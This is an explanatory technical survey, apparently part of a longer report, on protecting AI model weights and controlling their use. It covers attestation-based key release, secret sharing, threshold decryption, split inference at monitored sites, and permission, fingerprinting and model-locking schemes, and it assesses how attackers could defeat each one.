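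1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

chance of leaking at least once. Encrypting each copy with a different key limits the damage from the theft of a single key, but it doesn't help once the weights themselves are out, since every copy contains the same model.

As long as the enclave remains intact, the simplest way for the owner to regain control is a restart. Memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so if the enclave hasn't saved the weight key anywhere, it has to pass the check again to get it back. But the provider decides when to restart, and a server may run for months. In Li, Ma and Yan's system, the owner supplies the key once after each start and later clients use the model that is already loaded, so the owner has no further say until the machine restarts.

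The approved program could instead repeat the attestation at regular intervals and erase the weights if it didn't receive a renewal. With a 24-hour interval, the revocation delay would be 24 hours. This adds a license to the released key, with a license's disadvantages. An outage of more than a day would cut off legitimate users, and the provider might tamper with the clock that the enclave relies on. To avoid depending on the clock, the program could ask for renewal after producing a set number of answers.

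Another weakness of repeated attestation is that it relies on the program to erase the key after a refusal. An attacker who controls the enclave can keep the weights and ignore the next deadline. If the attacker has only forged a report, the approved program may never have run, so nothing will erase the key.

An owner can also let a key expire by re-encrypting the weights under a new key and configuring the service not to release the old one. This limits what somebody can do by breaking into the key service later. But the old key still decrypts every old copy of the file, including stolen copies that the owner can't delete. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may steal encrypted weights and store them until they find a way to decrypt them.

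Some designs do not need a live verifier. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes one for small devices whose main processor and AI accelerator share memory. To demonstrate the risk on such devices, Naskar recovered all the weights of three small models from an NVIDIA Jetson board using only administrator privileges. The proposed hardware would decrypt the weights 64 bytes at a time on their way to the accelerator, so they would never appear unencrypted in shared memory. Nobody has manufactured it, and its projected speed of 98.4% of the maximum memory rate comes from a performance model based on measurements of other hardware.

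In Naskar's design, the developer encrypts the weight key so that only one device can decrypt it, and only for one approved application. However, the encrypted key has no expiry date, and the device can decrypt it again after every restart without contacting anyone, so the developer can't refuse access later.

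## Splitting keys, weights or computation between parties

In Naskar's design, the device can run the model indefinitely because it holds everything it needs to decrypt the weights. A developer can prevent this by keeping part of the key, weights or computation with another party, so the device can't run the model without that party's help.

### Two shares of one key

The simplest way to split a key uses XOR, an operation that compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Suppose the key to a model's weights is 1011. (A real key would have 128 or 256 bits.) The developer picks four random bits, say 0110, as the customer's share and calculates the verifier's share from them:

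1011 XOR 0110 = 1101.

Combining the two shares gives back the key:

0110 XOR 1101 = 1011.

Neither share alone reveals anything about the key. For an attacker who has only 0110, each of the 16 possible keys corresponds to a different value of the missing share, and all 16 values are equally likely, so more computing power doesn't help. Cutting the key in half would be much weaker, since someone with the first half, 10, would have only four keys left to try.

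The developer can divide a key among more people in the same way, but all of them must then contribute. If one person loses their share, nobody can recover the key.

### Any two of three

Adi Shamir's 1979 secret sharing scheme still works if some shares are lost. To let any two of three holders recover a secret, it encodes the secret in a straight line and gives each holder one point on that line. Any two holders can work out the line from their points, but one point isn't enough to determine it.

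Suppose the secret is 5. The dealer, who creates the shares, picks a random slope, say 3, and uses the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 17),

where "mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three holders get f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

Holders 1 and 3 can recover it together. Between x = 1 and x = 3 the value rises by 6, so the slope is 3, and f(0) = 8 − 3 = 5. The other two pairs get the same answer.

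From its own share, holder 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If it were 16, the slope would be 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves 8. Every secret from 0 to 16 fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so holder 1 has learned nothing about the secret.

To require k holders instead of two, the dealer uses a curve that k points determine. A real scheme also replaces 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key.

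A dishonest holder can still corrupt the recovered secret. If holder 3 submits 15 instead of 14, combining it with holder 1's share gives the wrong secret, 13. Adding holder 2's share would reveal the error, because the three points no longer lie on a line, but it would not show who lied.

The choice of k and n balances the risk of theft against the risk of lost access. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing each holder's share, and each holder has a 10% chance of being unavailable when the customer needs the key. If these events are independent, the chances of theft and lost access are as follows.

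| Holders needed | Attacker gets enough shares | Too few holders available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 of 2 | 1% | 19% |
| 2 of 3 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A three-of-five scheme is better than a single holder on both counts. But real holders are rarely independent. Five employees who use the same login system may all lose their shares to the same attack.

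### Using a key without rebuilding it

Secret sharing protects a key while nobody is using it. If the holders have to combine their shares to use it, whoever controls the machine where they do this gets the whole key. Threshold decryption and threshold signing avoid this by having each holder do part of the calculation with its own share. Only the results are combined, so the key never exists in one place.

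The same three shares can show how this works for decryption. In one common type of encryption, the recipient decrypts a message by raising a number in the encrypted message to the power of the secret key. Suppose that number is 9, the key is 5, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by 103. The recipient needs 9⁵, which leaves a remainder of 30.

On a straight line, f(0) = 2 × f(1) − f(2), so the key is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Holder 1 therefore raises 9 to the power 2 × 8 = 16 and reports 23. Holder 2 raises 9 to the power −11 and reports 64, since negative powers also give whole numbers in this arithmetic. Multiplying the reports gives 23 × 64 = 1,472, which leaves 30. The holders have decrypted the message without revealing their shares or calculating the key. Anyone could work backward from the reports to the shares with numbers this small, but this is infeasible with full-sized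 numbers.

Threshold signing suits chip licenses, such as those Petrie proposes that several regulators sign. The signers jointly produce a single license, which permits only limited use even if stolen. Threshold decryption gives model weights less protection. It keeps the key secret, which protects any other files encrypted under the same key, but the machine that receives the decrypted file has an unencrypted copy of the model.

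The holders could instead decrypt only the model's answers. In *HE-OFT*, Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) built such a system for organizations that want to train a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) together. The model's last layer exists only in encrypted form. A server applies it using homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data. A group of the organizations then converts the encrypted answer so that only the one that asked can read it.

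The jointly trained classifier was right 61% to 79% of the time on five tasks, compared with 20% to 48% for a classifier trained by one organization alone. Each answer took 443 to 1,713 seconds on one processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU, which is far too slow for a chatbot, even though all but one layer of the model was public. The more efficient version used 13.5 MiB of traffic per answer. The implementation also requires every organization to take part in each answer, so any one of them can stop the service.

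Because the organizations can't see what they are decrypting, a dishonest server could send them a piece of the secret layer in place of an answer without their knowing. Kanpak and colleagues prove that any design in which the organizations decrypt whatever the server presents needs an honest server. The same problem could affect chip licenses. Requiring signatures from six regulators does little good if all six sign whatever a shared computer system shows them.

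### EigenAI's key service

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that uses a split key to settle disputes about AI answers. Operators run language models for users, who may want proof that an operator used the model it advertised. The operator publishes an encrypted record of each request and answer. If somebody disputes an answer, a committee decrypts the record and runs the request again. If the new answer doesn't match the original, the operator loses money it has deposited.

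The platform's private key can decrypt these records. A group of key holders stores the key as Shamir shares, and any t shares can rebuild it. The key holders act as the verifier, and the enclaves where the committee members rerun requests act as the controllers.

1. A committee member starts an enclave with the approved software, and the hardware produces an attestation report.
2. Each key holder checks that the report is genuine and recent and that it lists the approved software.
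3. Each holder that accepts the report opens an encrypted connection to the enclave and sends its share.
4. When t shares have arrived, the enclave rebuilds the key in memory, decrypts the record and reruns the request.
5. The enclave erases the key.

The committee compares the new answer with the published one byte by byte, so the model must produce exactly the same output each time it is given the same input. In 10,000 runs on H100 chips, every output matched, but outputs from an H100 never exactly matched those from an older A100, so the committee must use the same type of chip as the operator.

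An attacker who breaks into fewer than t holders learns nothing about the key, and a holder that sends its share to an unapproved machine gives away only that share. But all the holders rely on the same kind of evidence. An attacker who could forge an attestation report, perhaps with one of the keys that TEE.fail extracted, could show it to every holder and collect all the shares, however many holders there were.

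Rebuilding the key also puts every record from the same period at risk, not just the disputed one, and each committee member's enclave rebuilds it separately. If a committee had 100 members and each enclave had an independent 0.1% chance of leaking the key, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5% per dispute. With threshold decryption, the holders could decrypt only the disputed record for each enclave, so a compromised enclave would reveal only that record.

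Alves and colleagues limit the damage by replacing the key periodically. Each record lists the period it belongs to, and the holders refuse to release shares of retired keys. But the published records are permanent, so an attacker who has copied an old key can still read every record from that key's period, as can any t holders who kept their old shares and collude.

The key service protects the published records but does not hide a request from the operator that answers it. Alves and colleagues say the operator never sees unencrypted data, which is hard to reconcile with its job of running the model on the request and then encrypting the result.

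A developer could use the same steps to release a key to model weights. The enclave would then be at risk for longer, because it has to keep the decrypted weights in memory for as long as it serves the model, while a committee member can erase everything after one request. Alves and colleagues report tests of the model's repeatability and speed, but not of attacks on the key service.

### Two-person approval at Anthropic

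AI companies also require two people to agree before anyone can access their model weights. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends this for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models. No employee has standing access to the most important systems, and anyone who needs it must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a business reason. When it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among more than 100 security controls.

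Under this arrangement, software checks that a coworker has approved the request and then grants access. Neither employee holds a share of a key, so an attacker who can change the software, or who takes over an administrator's account that can change the rule, can get access without the coworker's approval. With secret sharing, changing the software would not give the attacker the missing share.

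However, software can enforce rules that secret sharing cannot, such as a time limit or a requirement to give a reason, and it can record who approved what. EigenAI uses both methods. Secret sharing ensures that an enclave needs t shares, and each holder's software determines whether to send one.

Two-person approval doesn't stop an employee with legitimate access from copying the weights. Anthropic therefore also limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights, in the hope of detecting a theft before it is complete. It gives no figures and calls these controls preliminary. A one-terabyte model would take about 28 hours to copy at 10 megabytes a second, and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

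### Leaving part of the model at a monitored site

A developer or government can also divide the model itself. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers, called activations, into another. The model runs the whole stack once for every token, which is a word or part of a word. For example, a monitored site could hold the only copy of one layer while an operator holds the rest.

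1. The operator runs the layers that come before the missing one.
2. It sends the resulting activations to the monitored site.
3. The site applies its layer and sends back the result.
4. The operator runs the remaining layers and gets the next token.
5. The operator and the site repeat these steps for each further token.

The site can stop the model in the middle of a sentence by refusing to answer, so the revocation delay is about one token.

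Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest this approach for treaties. A country could do most of its computing anywhere, including in secret data centers, and inspectors would need to monitor only the site that holds the missing model layer. That site would have to be secure against its host country, including insiders. They describe the idea as speculative, rate its feasibility as medium and estimate that developing it would take one to five years.

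Inspectors at the site would see activations instead of text, which makes it harder to tell what the model is doing. Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator also send the text of every request and answer, and that the site rerun a small sample in full to check that the text matches the activations. If the site reran a random 1% of requests, an operator who falsified 300 of them would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of escaping detection. But the site would need a complete copy of the weights for these checks, which would make it a much more valuable target for thieves than a site with a single layer.

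### The cost in delay and bandwidth

Every token has to wait for a round trip between the operator and the site. Cunningham (2026) measured this delay with the roles reversed in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*. To keep prompts private, a trusted local computer ran the first two and last two layers of Mistral 7B, a small language model, and a cloud server ran the 28 layers in between.

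With a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, the model produced roughly 8 to 11 tokens a second. Faster chips could not have raised this much, because each token needed a round trip, which limited the rate to 12.5 a second. Network routing mattered more than distance. Two cloud companies had GPUs in Texas, but one routed its traffic through servers in Virginia and reached only 1.2 tokens a second, while the other reached 11 to 17.

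Cunningham tried to save time by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one trip. This didn't change the output, but it produced only 1.2 to 1.3 tokens per trip on average. The final system ran at 8.7 to 9.3 tokens a second when each trip took about 80 milliseconds. Cunningham's model of the delays predicts 15 to 19 tokens a second at 20 milliseconds, so a monitored site in the same region would be much more practical than one on another continent.

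These speeds are tolerable for conversation, since people read slowly, but they are a serious handicap for an AI agent that writes long programs. At 9 tokens a second, 100,000 tokens would take about three hours. The delay limits each task separately, though, so an operator could still run many tasks at once.

The bandwidth is modest for one user. Each token requires sending 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, or about 8 kilobytes, in each direction. At 10 tokens a second, traffic in both directions totals about 160 kilobytes a second, or 1.6 gigabytes a second for 10,000 simultaneous users. Larger models require sending more numbers per token. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would also require an initial burst of about 80 megabytes in each direction before the model could begin its answer.

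### Relearning the missing part

An operator who wants to stop depending on the monitored site could train a replacement for the missing layer. Scher and Thiergart list this among the main obstacles to their proposal. Ordinary use supplies the training data, because every token gives the operator an example of the layer's input and output. At 10 tokens a second, one continuous task would produce 864,000 examples a day. The site can't hide the outputs, since the operator needs them to run the next layer.

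Refael, Hakim and colleagues (2024), in *SLIP*, a proposal mostly from Microsoft, try to make the missing part harder to relearn by choosing it more carefully. They split individual layers instead of removing a whole one. A layer's weights form one or more matrices, or grids of numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simpler ones, ordered from most to least influential. A trusted party keeps the most influential pieces, and the customer gets the rest.

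Removing a few pieces of a model can ruin it. In tests on GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama-2-7B, removing fewer than ten pieces from certain matrices in one block of layers raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from around 10 to thousands.

Refael and colleagues tested relearning by training the exposed part of Phi-2 on a public dataset for ten passes. Performance did not recover when they exposed between 92% and 97.5% of the model, but recovery became easier when they exposed more. The result is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because they used one small model, one dataset and a low-compute method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. Someone trying to restore a frontier model could spend far more on training and still spend less than building one from scratch would cost.

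The trusted party must also avoid revealing its part through the messages it exchanges with the customer. Suppose a layer has a single weight of 5, split so that the trusted party keeps 2 and the customer gets 3. For an input of 4, the layer's output is 20. A customer who sees the input and output can divide 20 by 4 and subtract 3 to learn the trusted party's secret 2.

SLIP hides the input by adding a random number, called a mask. With a mask of 7, the trusted party sends 4 + 7 = 11, and the customer returns 3 × 11 = 33. The trusted party subtracts the mask's effect, 3 × 7 = 21, which leaves 12. It then adds its own contribution, 2 × 4 = 8, to get the correct output of 20. The real system uses modular arithmetic, so the masked number is completely random to the customer.

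Refael and colleagues prove that if a customer follows the protocol, the messages don't help them steal the model. The proof assumes that the exposed weights are of almost no help in the first place, which the researchers call a hypothesis and which the relearning experiment tested. The proof also doesn't cover copying a model by training another model on its answers to many questions, which remains possible under any scheme that lets people use the model. *SLIP-SEC* (2025), a follow-up, adds formal definitions that cover customers who deliberately return wrong results.

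Splitting several layers can multiply the delay. In a simulation that split a third of the layers, the trusted server performed only 1.5% of the operations and took less than 1 millisecond, while the customer's device took about 150 milliseconds and data transfer took 71. On a slower network, if ten split layers each needed an 80-millisecond round trip, a single token would take at least 0.8 seconds. The trusted part therefore works best very close to the rest of the model, perhaps in an enclave on the same machine.

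### Reused masks

Several systems put the trusted part in an enclave and run most of the computation on an ordinary GPU beside it, an approach called partial shielding. This avoids the network delay, but the enclave needs the effect of each mask (21 in the example above), and finding it takes the same multiplication that the GPU is supposed to do for it. If every mask is new, the enclave can do these multiplications in advance but can't avoid them.

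Some designs save computation by preparing a small set of masks at startup and mixing them in different proportions each time. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, February 2026) showed that this is a basic cryptographic mistake. Each mixture looks random on its own, but they all come from the same small set, so someone who controls the GPU and watches enough of them can separate the masks from the data.

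Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets protecting one layer of Llama-3 8B in about six minutes. An attacker can use these secrets to reconstruct the protected weights. The attack also worked on models with 405 billion parameters. A related attack defeated the checks that two systems, Soter and TSQP, use to detect a GPU that returns false results.

Both attacks would work even against a perfect enclave. Schemes that use each mask only once, as SLIP's proof requires, do not have this flaw. But Saini and colleagues found that calculating new masks during use was too slow and needed too much memory for large models, which is why designers had reused them. Running the whole model in protected hardware, including a GPU with a confidential mode, removes the need for masks but makes the model vulnerable again to physical attacks on enclaves.

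### What a single compromise gains

Under a plain license, an attacker must either obtain the signing key or bypass the controller. Splitting a secret between parties blocks some of these attacks, but how much it helps depends on where the parties recombine the pieces.

| Scheme | What one stolen secret gives | What a compromised machine gives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain license | Signing key: unlimited licenses | Use of that chip without a license |
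| License with threshold signing | One share: nothing | Use of that chip without a license |
| Key split between customer and verifier | One share: nothing | Nothing before approval; the whole key afterward |
| Threshold decryption of answers | One share: nothing | A dishonest server can have the model decrypted |
| Split inference | The site's layer: a small part of the model | The rest of the model, plus examples for relearning the missing part |

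Threshold signing protects only the verifier, so it does nothing against an attacker who disables a chip's license check.

A split key also protects the weights from a compromised controller, but only until approval. Suppose the controller stores 0110 and the verifier stores 1101. Before approval, an attacker who breaks into either one gets a random number and learns nothing about the key, 1011. Once the verifier has sent its share, the controller has both. An attacker who has secretly taken over the controller can wait for the verifier to approve a legitimate request, then copy the key.

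In the earlier example, the verifier and the controller each had a 10% chance of being compromised. The attacker's chance of obtaining the key is then 1% before approval and 10% once the controller has rebuilt it. Attestation can reduce the 10% risk if it detects that the controller is compromised before the verifier sends its share.

Someone who steals the verifier's share and has a machine with a working controller can still send the share to the controller, which will rebuild the key and run the model. This gives them unauthorized use of the model but not a copy of the weights. To prevent this, the verifier can divide its share among several holders, but a customer who caches the share for offline use would undo that protection.

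## Openly distributed models that need permission to run

Some developers want to let anyone download a model but still require the owner's permission each time someone runs it. Users could keep their data on their own machines, and the owner could charge for use or refuse it. The permission check would be mostly software inside the downloaded file, running on a computer that the user controls completely.

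*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets out what such a scheme would have to achieve. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where a loyal model gives useful answers only after its owner has approved the request. No practical scheme yet achieves all three properties securely for a large model.

### One permission for each input

An ideal OML model would work as follows.

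1. The user computes a digest of the input and sends it to the owner, who acts as the verifier.
2. If the owner approves, it signs the digest with its private key and returns the signature as a permission.
3. The user gives the input and the permission to the model. With a valid permission, the model answers as the original would. Otherwise, it produces noise.

The digest keeps the input private, but an owner who sees only the digest can't tell whether the request is harmful. The owner can still refuse requests from particular users, but would need to see the input to refuse a request because of its purpose.

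Cheng and colleagues assume the attacker can inspect and change every part of the downloaded model and has collected answers to some approved requests. They define security with two tests.

- **Extraction resistance:** The attacker builds a separate model that needs no permission. The tester then draws a new input at random, and the attacker wins if the separate model's answer is as close to the original's as an approved answer would be.
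- **Forgery resistance:** The attacker sees a new input and tries to produce a permission that makes the protected model answer it properly.

A scheme passes if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a small chance of winning.

An ordinary digital signature prevents attackers from forging permission, but it is harder to stop them from extracting the model. If the program only checks the signature and then runs the model, an attacker can delete the check and keep the model.

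Cheng and colleagues therefore want to make the check part of the model's calculations. Many neural networks use an operation called ReLU, max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero. One of their proposals changes this to max(x, 1 − v), where v is 1 if the permission is valid and 0 otherwise. For x = −2, the result is 0 with permission and 1 without it, and such errors build up as the data passes through the network. But an attacker who works out what v does can fix it at 1, so the scheme also has to hide how the program works.

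### Why absolute protection is impossible

Cheng and colleagues prove that no OML scheme is secure against someone with unlimited computing power and unlimited approved requests. For example, if a model accepts only four-bit inputs, a user can request permission for each of the 16 possible inputs, write down the answers and use the list instead of the model. Real models have far too many possible inputs for a list, but a user can train a new model on the answers.

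They also estimate how many answers are enough. An attacker can learn to imitate the model to within an average error of ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

approved answers. Here d measures how complex the model is and C is a constant. Halving the permitted error requires four times as many answers. The proof assumes that the attacker can find the candidate model that best fits the answers, which may take an enormous amount of computing.

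Cheng and colleagues conclude that owners must limit the number of approved requests. A limit is necessary, but the formula doesn't show that any particular limit is safe. An attacker might need fewer answers if they start from another public model or use what they can learn from the protected file. Customers could also pool their answers, so ten customers with 100,000 each would have a million.

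### Program obfuscation

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is harder to understand. Ordinary methods rename parts of the program, rearrange its steps and add branches that do nothing. They require few resources, but Cheng and colleagues expect a dedicated team to defeat them eventually.

Cryptographers have a much stronger version, called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are the same size and always give the same output for the same input, nobody can feasibly tell which one they have after it has been obfuscated this way. For example, one program might calculate (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b².

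Indistinguishability obfuscation could protect the permission check. Suppose some version of the model exists from which an attacker can't remove the check. If the owner obfuscates a simple version that behaves identically, the result is indistinguishable from an obfuscated copy of the secure version. An attacker who could remove the check from the first could therefore remove it from the second. They could then defeat the secure version by obfuscating it themselves and removing the check from the result, which contradicts the assumption that its check can't be removed.

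Cheng and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that the ideal OML model is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model and nobody can forge the signatures. However, they assume without proof that a version with an inseparable check exists, which makes the theorem weaker than it first appears. They also say that the method is too slow to recommend in practice.

One alternative is to run the check and the model in a hardware enclave. Another is to publish the weights in encrypted form and use homomorphic encryption, so that the user runs the model without decrypting it and the owner decrypts only approved answers. Cheng and colleagues estimate that homomorphic encryption often makes computation 1,000 to 100,000 times slower. At those speeds, an answer that normally takes one second would take between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

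Cheng and colleagues describe the encrypted version as perfectly secure, but it has the same weakness as Kanpak and colleagues' classifier, because a dishonest user could submit encrypted weights in place of an answer. To prevent this, the user would need to prove that the submission is an answer, but Cheng and colleagues treat that proof as optional.

An owner could also protect only part of the model with an enclave or encryption and obfuscate the rest. To relearn the protected part, an attacker would have to buy answers. If the attack needed 10 million answers at one cent each, it would cost $100,000 plus training. A higher price would make theft more expensive, but honest customers would have to pay it too.

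### OML 1.0 replaces the lock with a fine

Cheng and colleagues' practical proposal, OML 1.0, is meant to detect unlicensed use of a model after it happens and make it unprofitable, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the model. They call this approach "next-day security".

Before releasing a copy, the platform that distributes the model trains it to give particular responses to a set of secret prompts. These pairs of prompts and responses are called fingerprints. A host, which is a company that wants to offer the model to the public, signs a license, deposits money as collateral and receives a fingerprinted copy. It must then get signed permission from the platform for every request it answers.

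To catch cheating, investigators called provers pose as ordinary users and send some of the secret prompts. If a host returns the fingerprinted response but has no permission for that request, the platform takes some or all of the host's collateral.

Suppose a host avoids payment by skipping the permission step for a fraction α of its requests. If every fingerprint still works, the host escapes n independent tests with probability

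(1 − α)ⁿ.

A host that skips 5% of requests has about a 0.6% chance of escaping 100 tests.

Fine-tuning (further training on new data) can erase fingerprints. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, roughly half or more of the fingerprints survived ordinary fine-tuning when a model had up to 2,000 of them. If each fingerprint has a 50% chance of surviving, the same host's chance of escaping detection rises to 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 8%. A host that tried to remove the fingerprints might have a higher chance.

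The number of fingerprints is also limited. Cheng and colleagues put up to 1,024 into Mistral 7B while keeping its accuracy close to normal. Secret prompts made of random text did less damage to the model than prompts that resembled normal language, but a host could more easily recognize and block them. The researchers had to average the new weights with the original ones to recover most of the accuracy lost with the normal-looking prompts.

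Proving a violation can also reveal the fingerprints used to detect it, and the host can then block those prompts. If each dispute revealed 100 fingerprints, a supply of 1,000 would last ten disputes. Cheng and colleagues consider checking a fingerprint without revealing it an unsolved problem. Hosts could also weaken the fingerprints by averaging the weights of several differently marked copies, or train a new model on the old one's outputs.

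### Use that never becomes public

The fines work best against a business that offers the model openly and has money to lose. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama license, which requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission. A company of that size can't easily hide the service, so the main difficulty is proving which model it uses.

Someone who runs the model only on their own computers never answers a prover's question. The number of tests n is zero, and the chance of escape is

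(1 − α)⁰ = 1,

even if they never request permission. A thief hasn't deposited any collateral either, so increasing the amount makes no difference. The same is true of a group that publishes selected outputs but never lets outsiders enter their own prompts.

OML 1.0 is therefore a reasonable way to enforce commercial licenses, but it does not stop a criminal group or a secret state laboratory from using a dangerous model. It also does not meet Cheng and colleagues' definition of loyalty, which requires the model to withhold an unapproved output before anyone sees it. In the detailed version of the protocol, the host sends every user's request to the platform, which removes much of the privacy of running a model locally.

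### Canceling a scaling factor with a user key

Other researchers damage the model before distributing it and give authorized users a key that repairs it. *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme, KeyObf, which damages the model by scaling some of its numbers.

Suppose one layer of a model takes an input x and calculates 3x + 2. For x = 5, the correct output is 17. The owner multiplies the layer's numbers by 4 before release, so the distributed layer calculates 12x + 8 and gives 68. A user whose key contains the factor 1/4 can multiply 68 by it to get 17. Without the key, the next layer receives 68 instead.

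The real scheme uses scaling factors between 0.1 and 0.4 and leaves part of the correction in the file. For example, a factor of 0.25 needs a correction of 4, which might be split into 0.2 in the file and 20 in the user's key, since 0.2 × 20 = 4. Each output channel of a protected layer can have its own key factor.

The owner encrypts the same set of key factors separately for each user. If a user has the wrong key, the software can't decrypt the factors and refuses to run. When Song and colleagues bypassed this check, the model gave invalid outputs because it still lacked the factors. A version without key factors ran normally after the bypass, so the factors add protection beyond the check itself.

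Song and colleagues tested six image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Average accuracy was 71.39% before locking and 71.38% with the key. Average running time rose 88%, from 209 to 391 milliseconds, and almost all of the increase came from the other obfuscation methods.

They also tried to find the key's factors for one classifier by guessing values and measuring the results. With ten factors, all three attempts recovered at least 90% of the original accuracy within 2,000 guesses. Every attempt failed with 88 or more factors, and the most detailed version used 352.

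The result supports using many factors, but a determined attacker could make many more than 2,000 guesses. The search also treated the model as a black box. An attacker who understood its structure could use ordinary training methods to adjust all 352 factors at once. Song and colleagues did not test this attack or try fine-tuning the locked model.

### Withholding the most important neurons

AdaLoc, presented in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), removes part of the model instead of scaling it. It uses the 5% of neurons with the largest weights as the key and sets those weights to zero in the distributed file. An authorized user restores the original values.

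ResNet-152, an image classifier, scored 88.88% on CIFAR-100 with the key and 1.02% without it, about the same as random guessing. AdaLoc also worked on BERT, an older language model, whose accuracy at sorting news articles into four categories fell from 87.2% to 25.3% without the key.

AdaLoc mainly addresses a problem with earlier locks, which could stop working when somebody fine-tuned the model for a new task. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories, three earlier schemes let unauthorized users reach 80% to 93% accuracy after such an update. With AdaLoc, the owner updates only the key neurons, so the public part of the model stays the same. Unauthorized accuracy remained at 10% after the update.

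This restriction sometimes reduces the accuracy that authorized users get. On a tweet sentiment test, the language model RoBERTa reached 67.45% when Wang and colleagues updated only the key neurons, compared with 73.50% when they updated the whole model. They do not report AdaLoc's effect on running time.

They also tried to restore the locked classifiers by fine-tuning them on up to 20% of the original type of data. This recovered accuracies of at most 6.1% on CIFAR-100, 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in ten categories.

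These figures probably reflect a weak attack more than a strong lock. Twenty percent of the Fashion-MNIST training set is 12,000 labeled pictures. A simple classifier trained from scratch on that many would normally get around 80% right, so an attacker would do much better by discarding the locked model and training a new one. A convincing test needs an attack that performs at least as well as training from scratch.

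Wang and colleagues also cite an estimate that recovering the missing weights could take a supercomputer millions of years, but an attacker only needs replacement weights that work.

### Moving the key into an adapter

*LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) locks models that rely on adapters for particular tasks. Like SLIP, it removes the most influential pieces of each layer, usually four, from the public model. It then combines the removed pieces with the adapter's weights and stores the strongest part of the result in a hardware enclave as a key.

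As a simplified example, suppose the original model has a weight of 10 and the adapter adds 1. The public model might contain 3, the public part of the adapter 2 and the key 6. These add up to 11, the correct weight for the adapter's task.

Ahn and colleagues tested LoREnc on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which generates images from text. Without the key, the model's CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its description, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. With the key, the scores on five adapter tasks matched those of the unlocked model. The scheme added less than 1% to the model's size and computation. On a smartphone, which had only enough memory to run the middle part of the model, running time rose by 0.22%.

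Fine-tuning recovered much of the loss. With 1,000 training samples the score rose to 0.159, and with 100,000 it reached 0.231. The second figure restores

(0.231 − 0.118) ÷ (0.267 − 0.118) = 76%

of the lost score after a single pass through the data. Ahn and colleagues call this far below the original. But LoREnc is more a delay than a barrier to an attacker with 100,000 images.

Removing 64 pieces per layer instead of four limited the recovered score to 0.187, about 41% of the loss, but made the model 28% slower on the phone.

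| Scheme and test | With the key | Without the key | Extra running time | After fine-tuning without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KeyObf, average of six image classifiers on CIFAR-100 | 71.38% (71.39% before locking) | Refuses to run; invalid output if bypassed | 88% | Not tested |
| AdaLoc, ResNet-152 on CIFAR-100 | 88.88% (87.35% with ordinary fine-tuning) | 1.02% | Not reported | At most 6.1%, using up to 20% of the data |
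| LoREnc, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | No measurable loss on five tasks | CLIP score of 0.118 (0.267 before locking) | 0.22% for part of the model | CLIP score of 0.231, using 100,000 samples |

### What an authorized user can do after unlocking

In the ideal OML scheme, each permission covers one input, so the owner can stop a user at their next request. The keys in KeyObf, AdaLoc and LoREnc have no expiry date or limit on the number of uses. Unless the owner adds another control, a user who has unlocked the model can keep running it offline indefinitely, for any purpose, even after the owner decides to stop them. Song and colleagues leave revocation and limits on time or use to future work.

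A dishonest user may also be able to share the unlocked model. KeyObf gives every user the same key factors, so one leak unlocks every copy, and the factors themselves don't show who leaked them. Song and colleagues assume that authorized users will not share their keys. Both Wang and colleagues and Ahn and colleagues suggest keeping the keys in an enclave. This makes sharing harder, but an attack on the enclave could expose the keys.

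With AdaLoc, the owner can change the key at each update and withhold the new one from a user who has lost permission. That user can still run the old version with the old key. Losing updates may be enough of a penalty for a business that needs the latest model, but it doesn't remove any dangerous capability the old version had.

### From small models to frontier models

The tests mostly cover image classifiers, small language models and an older image generator. Wang and colleagues note that they have not tested AdaLoc on generative models, whose abilities may be spread more widely across their weights. The right settings can also vary between models. When Ahn and colleagues removed four pieces per layer from Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, its pictures still showed recognizable dogs and airplanes. They had to remove 16 per layer to make the images meaningless.

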